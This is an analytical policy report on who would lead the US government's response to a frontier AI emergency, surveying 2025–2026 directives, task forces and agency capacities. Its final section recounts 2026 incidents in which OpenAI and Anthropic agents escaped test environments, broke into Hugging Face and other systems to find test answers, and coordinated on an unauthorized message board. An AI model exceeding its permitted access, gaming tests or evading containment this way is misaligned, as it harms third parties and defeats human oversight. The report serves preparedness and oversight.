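# Who would lead the US government's response to a frontier AI emergency

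## What a frontier AI emergency is and what a lead agency does

When a disaster strikes the United States, many federal agencies respond, and one of them, called the lead agency, usually directs the rest. A law, order or plan assigns it that role for a certain kind of incident. The others, called supporting agencies, supply people, information or legal powers. After a hurricane, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates the federal response.

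It is much less clear who would take charge if a foreign spy service copied one of the most powerful AI models, if such a model helped somebody cause a disaster, or if it began to act in ways that its developer could not stop. As of early December 2026, many federal bodies are responsible for parts of the response, and no published law, order or plan appears to put one of them in charge of the whole. The White House has not publicly given that job to its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on AI emergencies, goes further, saying that no federal plan covers the moment when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A classified plan could exist, but it would be of little use in the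 first hours to power companies, hospitals and AI developers that had never seen it.

These are the bodies most likely to have a part:

- The FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation), in the Justice Department, investigates crimes, espionage and computer intrusions. On 30 November 2026 it began a 90-day campaign through all 55 of its field offices to help organizations withstand AI-driven attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026).
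- CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, water systems and the like to defend against cyberattacks and recover from them.
- FEMA (the Federal Emergency Management Agency), also in Homeland Security, coordinates federal help after disasters.
- The NSA (National Security Agency) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
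- The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) is Commerce's office for testing AI models. No statute authorizes it, as America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out, so it rests on executive decisions.
- The Department of Health and Human Services handles public health emergencies, including outbreaks.
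- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, holds much of the government's nuclear expertise and helps restore power and fuel supplies.
- The National Cyber Director heads a White House office whose purpose, as Lawfare describes it, is to coordinate cyber policy where risks cut across agencies.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organization, defines the frontier by capability and deliberately sets no threshold for size or training compute. That keeps the definition current but makes it hard for emergency planners to use, because a legal trigger needs a threshold that an official can check quickly at any hour, and "among the most capable" is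 hard to check.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) singles out weights for protection because they embody everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. In some cases, a thief gets the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Some developers publish their weights. Nobody needs to steal these open-weight models, but people can still misuse them.

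An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the examples of creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents.

Loss of control is harder to define. In this report, it means that an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended and they cannot promptly stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, reserves the term for more serious cases, in which systems are outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses it whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It also describes three degrees: deviation (little harm, easy to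 interrupt), bounded loss of control (serious harm that people can still interrupt) and strict loss of control (serious harm that people can hardly interrupt).

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that, under the broadest definition of a frontier AI emergency, a chatbot that slips past one of its own guardrails would count. Such incidents are far too common and too small for a federal response. Under the narrowest definition, the government would have to wait until the situation was close to hopeless before calling it an emergency. A definition based on whether the operator can promptly stop the system falls between the two, and has the advantage that a duty officer can ask the company by phone.

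A frontier AI emergency is a theft, a large-scale incident or a loss of control that involves a frontier model and needs a government response within hours or days. The time limit excludes slow harms, such as a society's gradual overdependence on AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts this overdependence as a form of accidental loss of control, which may be right, but an emergency center could do little about it.

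### Three kinds of emergency

The first kind is the theft of a model's weights. Intelligence officers might discover it when they pick up foreign communications about the model, or the company's security staff might notice data leaving the building. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues wrote, a company insider helps a foreign state copy a model while its developer is still planning to pause work on it for safety reasons. Wasil and colleagues see few options once the weights have been copied, since nobody can recall them, so they focus mostly on prevention. A response would matter most while the thieves are still preparing or copying.

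The second kind of emergency is a large-scale incident that a model causes or enables. A person might use a model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or the model's own failure might do the damage. For the upper end of the scale, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests loss of life, mass injury or loss of property comparable to a major natural disaster or worse. Such an incident would probably look at first like an ordinary emergency, such as a cluster of strange illnesses or a utility locked out of its control room, and investigators might not learn of the model's part until days later.

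Cyberattacks already show how that could happen. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that it had responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI tools to automate their work, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The agency gave no count, but said the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the attackers' techniques, which means an AI-driven break-in can look much like any other.

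The third kind of emergency is an AI system acting outside human control. The developer might discover it in its logs, an employee might report it, or an outsider might find an agent in their own network. Warning could come late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, puts the gap between one 2026 breach by an OpenAI agent and OpenAI's notice to Australia at 84 days.

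One of the three can lead to another. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, thieves run a stolen model without proper safeguards and lose control of it. A case that began as an FBI investigation of a suspected spy becomes a kind of emergency that no criminal investigator has handled.

### Five jobs

Whoever led the response would have to receive the alarm, decide what kind of incident it is, direct the other agencies, use or request legal powers, and speak to the public.

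Receiving the alarm requires a phone number that people know and someone answering who understands the call. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at the AI company do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends at least one hotline with staff who can recognize an AI emergency. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report certain AI incidents, but The Future Society argues that a reporting requirement does not by itself trigger a response.

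How an incident is classified determines almost everything that follows. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarizes ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October 2026 for incidents with rogue agents. According to TechRadar, the guidance treats an agent's actions as instructed, and so not as a control incident, if an attacker steered it by prompt injection, meaning commands hidden in text the agent reads. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems, the event could therefore be a control failure or a cyberattack, depending on whether an attacker had steered it, which investigators may need days to establish.

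Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which automated systems interact too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalating measures and repeated checks that the threat is gone, because a contained system might have left dormant copies elsewhere. Officials who mistook an adversarial case for an accident could restore the network too early.

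Directing the other agencies means assigning tasks and settling disputes. For example, investigators may want to leave a compromised server running so they can trace the attacker, while cyber defenders want to take it offline immediately. Wasil and colleagues list three steps for the first 48 hours after signs of runaway AI progress: halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. They assign all three to "the federal government". The plan is reasonable at that level of generality, but it doesn't make any particular agency responsible for carrying it out.

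A lead agency seldom holds every legal power it needs, so it must know whom to ask, such as prosecutors for a warrant or the president for an emergency declaration. Gruetzemacher's scale of measures starts with closer monitoring and isolating a single system. It then moves to cutting off parts of the network and denying the AI system computing power, and ends with shutting down electricity and accepting catastrophic side effects. He argues that the government needs national security-level authorization procedures in place before it could use the escalating measures. An agency that had to work out the legal basis during the incident would probably lose the hours when milder measures would still have been enough.

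Speaking to the public includes speaking to everyone who has to act, such as banks, hospitals and foreign governments, which would want to know whether to disconnect from a service. The AI company, advised by its own lawyers and protecting its reputation, would also be making statements.

Leading the response to an emergency is different from regulating AI or owning its risks. In the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, these three roles fell to different organizations. The company owned the risk and shut down its pipeline, while the Transportation Security Administration oversaw pipeline security. The White House chose the Energy Department to lead the federal response, which made sense because the public faced a fuel shortage. In AI, the developer owns the risk and can usually shut the system down, and CAISI's skill at testing models does not equip it to run a crisis. Congress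 also lacks a clear lead. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, a September 2026 *New York Times* report by Sanger and Volz, found no single committee well placed to take the lead on AI.

### Why settle it beforehand

Hurricane Katrina is the best-documented American case of unclear roles slowing a response. The National Response Plan, then less than a year old, gave the coordinating role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff. The storm came ashore on the morning of 29 August 2005, but Chertoff did not formally designate it an "incident of national significance", or name FEMA's director Michael Brown as the principal federal official, until about 36 hours later. The House committee that investigated concluded that Chertoff should have made the designation at least two days before landfall.

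Even then, the lines of authority remained unclear. Under the plan, the principal federal official could not command the federal coordinating officer, a separate official who controlled disaster aid on the ground. Brown later told senators that he had bypassed Chertoff and dealt directly with the White House. Congress changed the arrangement in 2006 and made the head of FEMA the president's principal adviser on emergency management.

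Unclear roles were one of several problems during Hurricane Katrina. Levees failed, supplies ran short, and state and city officials made serious mistakes. The response plan named a lead official but left vague when his authority began and whom it covered, which suggests that naming a lead is not enough. Katrina was also a familiar kind of disaster that forecasters had seen coming for days, whereas an AI emergency might arrive with no forecast and no agreed name.

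Other governments have not solved this either. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that emergency response and learning from incidents were among the most evident gaps, though it warned against reading its sample as a ranking. China does have a single framework for all kinds of emergencies, which, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, sets out clear responsibilities and could serve as a basis for handling AI emergencies.

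Choosing one US agency to lead the response to every AI emergency could be a mistake. A theft calls for the FBI's skills, an engineered outbreak for the health department's, and a runaway AI agent for people who can get a data center switched off. A rule for choosing the lead agency might work as well as naming one in advance, if it specified which official chooses, how soon, and who acts in the meantime.

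## Which federal bodies have been given AI security tasks since 2025

Since July 2025, the White House and Congress have given AI security work to more than ten federal bodies. Most of this work is testing models, protecting government networks and writing strategies. Judging by the published texts and press reports, no directive puts any of these bodies in charge of responding to a frontier AI emergency. The closest is a task force that President Trump created in October 2026, but its job is to recommend improvements.

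### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended policies, on 23 July 2025. One short passage concerns AI incidents, and it has three recommendations:

- NIST, including CAISI, should work with AI and cybersecurity companies to bring AI into the standards, response frameworks and equipment that incident response teams use.
- CISA's playbooks, which set out the steps federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, should cover AI systems. An agency's security chief would have to consult its chief AI officer and CAISI, among others.
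- The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems.

The White House set no deadlines for this work. It gave NIST the lead on standards, which is a different job from leading a response. The recommendations also seem to assume that the affected organization owns the AI system and that its staff can handle the problem after taking advice. That would suit an agency whose chatbot a hacker had taken over. If thieves were copying a private company's model, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the company might all expect to make the decisions, and the plan doesn't specify which of them should.

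NIST followed up with a workshop in May 2026, and in October it joined CISA and the NSA in publishing the ten voluntary practices for rogue agents. The practices can help an organization contain an agent, but they don't give any of the three agencies authority over the others.

Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 as part of the annual defense act signed in December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The committee assesses where AI is heading, what risks it poses and what adversaries are doing with it. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. This is long-range planning, and a committee on that schedule would be no use in a two-day crisis.

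### The directives of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summoned the heads of the largest banks the same day. In June, Trump signed the next directives, an executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum for the national security agencies. The most useful guide to both is *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an agency-by-agency account by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices.

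Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. These are the main tasks under it:

- The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and military networks, had 30 days to prioritize their defense, according to the copy of the order in Open Gov by Base's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That put the deadline at 2 July.
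- CISA issues binding directives that make civilian agencies speed up their own cyber defenses. It also helps states and the operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, in some cases including frontier models.
- The Treasury leads a new "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", through which AI companies and infrastructure operators scan software for flaws, confirm them and decide which fixes go out first.
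- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at hacking.
- The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A voluntary framework, which the Treasury helps to lead, lets developers share models with the government before release.
- The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, expands the hiring of cybersecurity staff.

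Nearly all of this work happens before an emergency. The clearinghouse comes closest to a response role, since it could help if a model exposed thousands of software flaws at once. But it handles flaws and fixes, so it would have little to offer if an agent escaped from its developer or someone stole a model.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers AI in the national security agencies. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, including the attorney general, the FBI director, the secretary of homeland security and the national cyber director, but not the secretaries of commerce or health.

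Under the memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center builds partnerships with companies that want help protecting their technology. These can include help with vetting staff, better security for data centers, and joint exercises in which testers attack a company's systems. The center also helps companies resist distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. Of all the tasks in the two directives, these partnerships do the most to prevent model theft, but they are voluntary for companies and, in Horizon's account, cover only prevention.

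The other tasks are less directly related to emergency response. The Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence collection and analysis on foreign AI. The Energy Department supplies computing facilities and a test range, and the State Department helps write a strategy for working with allies. The NSA also co-leads a joint strategy for managing AI risk, which the national security adviser reviews before publication. That strategy could in principle assign emergency roles, but Horizon mentions only baseline security practices.

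The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "clear lines of accountability" for AI systems that the military and the intelligence agencies use. A commander would have to answer for a military system that misbehaved, but the promise doesn't extend to commercial models.

NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. Biden's memorandum had made CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary model testing. This was not an emergency role either, but it gave companies a familiar office that knew their models and could have become an emergency contact.

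CAISI's position since then shows that a directive can be a poor guide to who does the work. The June order required only that its parent agency, NIST, be consulted about the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Some people expected model testing to move to the NSA, while OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do it. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

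Horizon also points out that the agencies leading in June were doing so because the latest advance was in hacking. The Treasury, for example, had done very little on AI policy six months earlier. An advance in biology would probably bring in other offices, and neither FEMA nor the Department of Health and Human Services has an entry in Horizon's list.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. It requires no change to regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Most accounts describe only the new wording, but ExecutiveGov's article on the Justice Department suggests that the order also called for a new body. That would matter because an executive order gives a task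 force a firmer basis than an announcement does.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Its job is to coordinate the government's AI work so that the United States stays ahead in the technology, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement did not mention emergencies.

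The charter of the Super Intelligence Force gives it AI security tasks. Politico obtained a copy, and three people familiar with the discussions confirmed that it was genuine, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian version of Politico's report. Under the charter, the Force must identify ways for the government and private companies to better prepare for and respond to threats to the country. It must also review how AI companies tell the government about security breaches and hacks, and recommend improvements to the government's response. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), these improvements should rely on powers the government already has.

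Naming a lead agency would fit easily within that task, but the reports don't show that the White House has asked for this. Many other subjects in the charter would also take up the Force's time, including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of too much regulation. The charter covers financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply.

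Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force and has three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management.
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and the NSA and the health department have representatives on it. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, are outside advisers.

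None of the four leaders runs an agency that normally manages domestic emergencies. According to the reports, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and FEMA, is one of the departments that the Force works with on its recommendations. This arrangement may be reasonable for a group that is writing policy, but it would be odd for one meant to run a response.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted the charter. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and other reports describe how it divided the work:

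- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response.
- Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility, with the Justice Department among its members.
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that AI companies signed in September.
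- Sacks leads a risk study. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs, is writing a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

The White House's description of Michael's role is almost entirely about a system through which AI companies would warn the government of incidents, although his committee's title includes the word "response". Nobody has said publicly that the committee is also working out which agency would act on those warnings.

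So far the Force has focused on the companies. In October its leaders warned them that they would not tolerate late notification, though the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These precautions are sensible and may make an emergency less likely, but CNA's account of the meeting gives no deadlines for federal agencies.

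The charter gives the Force 120 days, which would end around 12 February 2027, counting from 15 October. Wiles can then extend the Force or pass its functions to another government agency, according to N1. The reports do not name an agency. A permanent body might eventually take over the work this way, but the functions it would inherit are studying, coordinating and recommending. It would still need to be given the power to direct a response.

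Kupor, however, told Curi that the Force might recommend that several agencies share AI regulation, though he thought it was too early to know. That would not settle which agency would lead in an AI emergency, because regulating an industry and leading the response to its emergencies can be separate roles, as the Colonial Pipeline case showed.

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, objected that the Force has no lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or mostly publicity. Trahan's objection has some merit for emergencies in particular, because a company deciding today whom to call in March 2027 can't be sure that the Force will still exist.

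### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, whose name is easy to confuse with that of Clayton's group. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a 13 October memo, and the department announced it on 5 November. Blanche's two designees, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss, co-chair it. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

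The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force organizes the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, settles overlaps between investigations and recommends enforcement priorities, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis that quotes the memo. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It absorbed an AI task force that the previous attorney general, Pam Bondi, set up in January, mainly to challenge state AI laws in court.

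The task force would be useful in an emergency mainly because it tracks cases. When it asks, prosecutors and other parts of the department should tell it that they are opening an AI-related investigation, and notify it again before they file charges or settle. If two US attorneys were unknowingly investigating the same stolen model, the task force could spot the overlap. ExecutiveGov reports that prosecutors may skip these notifications in urgent situations, such as an imminent threat to public safety. The exception makes sense because evidence could disappear while they wait, but it means the task force could be the last part of the department to hear about a fast-moving emergency.

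Its authority is limited to the department, so it cannot settle a dispute between the FBI and CISA over whether to take a compromised server offline.

### Who has which job

The table shows which of a lead agency's five jobs each body's tasks cover. It includes only tasks assigned since July 2025, so it omits older powers such as the FBI's authority to investigate computer intrusions. A dash means that no reported task covers the job.

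| Body | Receive the alarm | Decide what kind of incident it is | Direct other agencies | Use or request legal powers | Speak to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Designing a warning system for AI companies | — | Coordinates policy, with no reported power to give orders | Recommends better use of existing powers | — |
| Justice Department task force | Hears about AI cases when it asks | — | Only within the department | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits | — |
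| CISA | — | — | Orders civilian agencies to secure their own networks | Binding directives to those agencies | — |
| NSA | — | Decides which models are "covered", but does not classify incidents | — | — | — |
| Treasury | Collects reports of software flaws | — | — | — | — |
| CAISI | — | Tests models, but does not classify incidents | — | — | — |
| Director of National Intelligence | Gathers intelligence on foreign AI | — | — | — | — |
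| National Cyber Director | — | — | Consulted on CISA's directives | — | — |
| Energy Department | — | — | — | — | — |

The last column is empty, and the second lists only work done before an incident. In the first hours of an emergency, somebody would have to decide whether a strange event was a theft, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and no directive since 2025 appears to assign that decision to anyone.

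The column on directing other agencies needs more care because "coordinate" can imply a lot of authority or very little. CISA can issue a binding order for a civilian agency to fix a flaw by a certain date. The Force reports to the president, who can turn its recommendations into orders or ignore them. Clayton's main job doesn't provide the missing authority, because the Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies but doesn't command CISA or run the FBI's criminal investigations.

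The Force could plausibly end up in charge anyway. Its chair can reach the president quickly, its members already deal with the AI companies, and several of them run large organizations. Hegseth, for example, can give orders to the military without anyone's recommendation. In an emergency, Trump might tell Clayton to take over.

That might work, but it would happen after the emergency had begun, and the agencies would have had no chance to practice. An intelligence chief would also be an awkward choice to direct searches of American companies or reassure the public. The arrangement would depend on a group that may cease to exist in February.

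### Staff and money

CISA has the most operational work under the June order, but it lost about a third of its staff in the year before Horizon's June 2026 account. It had somewhat more than 3,000 employees at the beginning of 2025, so the loss is around a thousand people. It was also on its third acting director and had no recent Senate-confirmed director. An acting director can sign the same directives as a confirmed one, but may find it harder to win an argument with a cabinet secretary during an emergency.

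The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order and advises on nearly every step of it. The office has a few dozen staff, and some of its AI specialists had recently left. Clayton's office is shrinking too. In August 2025 his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40 percent.

Recent budget figures for CAISI are harder to find. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024, while Britain initially put £100 million into its equivalent body. If CAISI's budget is still in its predecessor's range, it could probably lend a few experts to a crisis but not staff a response around the clock for weeks.

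The NSA has one of the government's largest pools of skilled cyber specialists, and its director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. On capacity alone, the NSA would be a strong candidate to lead the response, at least in an emergency that involved hacking. But it is a spy agency inside the Pentagon, and OpenAI and others in the industry were already uneasy about letting it test their models.

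## How the government responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into computer systems they had no permission to use, including some run by governments. In the cases with a detailed public record, the AI companies and the victims found and stopped the intrusions themselves. Federal agencies usually heard about them afterwards, and their visible response was mostly to monitor, ask questions and write guidance.

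None of these incidents did damage on the scale of a disaster. The most serious was OpenAI's accidental attack on the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI lost control of its agents, and for days nobody there stopped them or knew what they were doing. The incident is probably the best evidence so far of how a warning about a frontier model reaches the federal government.

### The attack on Hugging Face

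In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Some of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

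- 27 June: A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- 5 July: After another alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server that supplied software to the test environment. They took the server offline and tightened access. Testing resumed on 7 July.
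- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, copied credentials and downloaded private code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out.
- 16 July: Hugging Face made the intrusion public. It blamed an autonomous agent system but didn't know which AI model was behind it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.
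- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A new alert at OpenAI led back to the hacking test. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face knew that an attacker had taken the same credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence.
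- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, dates the first conversation between the two companies to around 20 July. OpenAI's message of 17 July was a customer's question about its data, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

Between the 19 July alert and the shutdown, agents in a separate test were taking control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. For several hours, the company had an ongoing incident with agents it did not control, and no public account appears to show that any federal agency knew.

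### Who in the government knew

The FBI seems to have heard about the breach first, from the victim, Hugging Face. Reuters' unnamed sources said the company had already called the bureau by the time OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face mentioned only "law enforcement agencies", so the claim that it called the FBI depends on those sources. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint now that OpenAI had come forward.

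Calling the police made sense on 16 July, when Hugging Face thought it was dealing with an unknown attacker. It made less sense by 21 July, when Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. By then, the urgent work was to check that every agent had stopped and to find out what else they had broken into, and OpenAI did both. It found that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and it contacted their owners itself.

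No published account appears to show that anyone told CISA or CAISI about the incident before OpenAI announced it, or that either agency investigated afterwards. The agencies may have helped in private, since such work is often confidential. But OpenAI's account of its response lists outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organizations, Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised server software, and no federal agency. OpenAI's 21 July announcement (OpenAI, 2026) cited the British government's AI Security Institute, which had evaluated one of the models, but no American body.

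The White House knew about the incident by the time the news was public. A White House official said Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The official did not say who had briefed him. Kratsios' office advises the president on science and technology, so it was a reasonable place to send the news, but it could not contain a hacking incident.

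OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke with OpenAI employees after the announcement. So if CISA or CAISI heard nothing, the reason was probably not that OpenAI lacked contacts in Washington.

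Members of Congress proposed new laws within days. On 31 July, ten days after the disclosure, the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Although they are among the lawmakers closest to CISA's work, their letter cites no findings from CISA or any other agency, only OpenAI's announcement and articles by Reuters, *Wired* and *Business Insider* (House Homeland Security Democrats, 2026).

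### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, released a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had requested the analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In an outside review, METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. About 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a message board that OpenAI never authorized, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were involved.

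However, the limit on dates excluded the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI had its best chances to prevent the attack, and the week in which the two companies worked out what had happened. For those periods, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI was fairly candid, acknowledging that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's report to describe several warnings that the company had missed.

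OpenAI's account was also incomplete. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts at Hugging Face and sent unusual files to its servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of that activity in August, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researchers found no evidence that the May attempt led to a breach. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

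No federal agency appears to have published its own findings about the Hugging Face attack. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates and publishes its findings, and the airline doesn't choose which days the board may examine.

### Other incidents

On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to TechRadar. It is unclear whether any US agency knew before the Australians did, or which one should have passed on a warning. The State Department deals with foreign governments, while CISA works with foreign cyber defense agencies.

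OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. The company found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news service, reported that the incidents dated back to April.

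In August, while preparing records for METR, the company found a fourth case, in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January. Its first review had missed the case, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records. The company said it had notified everyone affected, but it is unclear whether it told a federal agency about any of the four cases before publishing them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's own containment measures, which included pausing evaluations and adding a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

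OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported this in September 2026, when OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Press accounts differ on whether the probing or a later incident led to the pause. It is unclear when OpenAI told the agencies that ran the sites and whether any of them had noticed the agents first, and both facts are important to the question of who responds.

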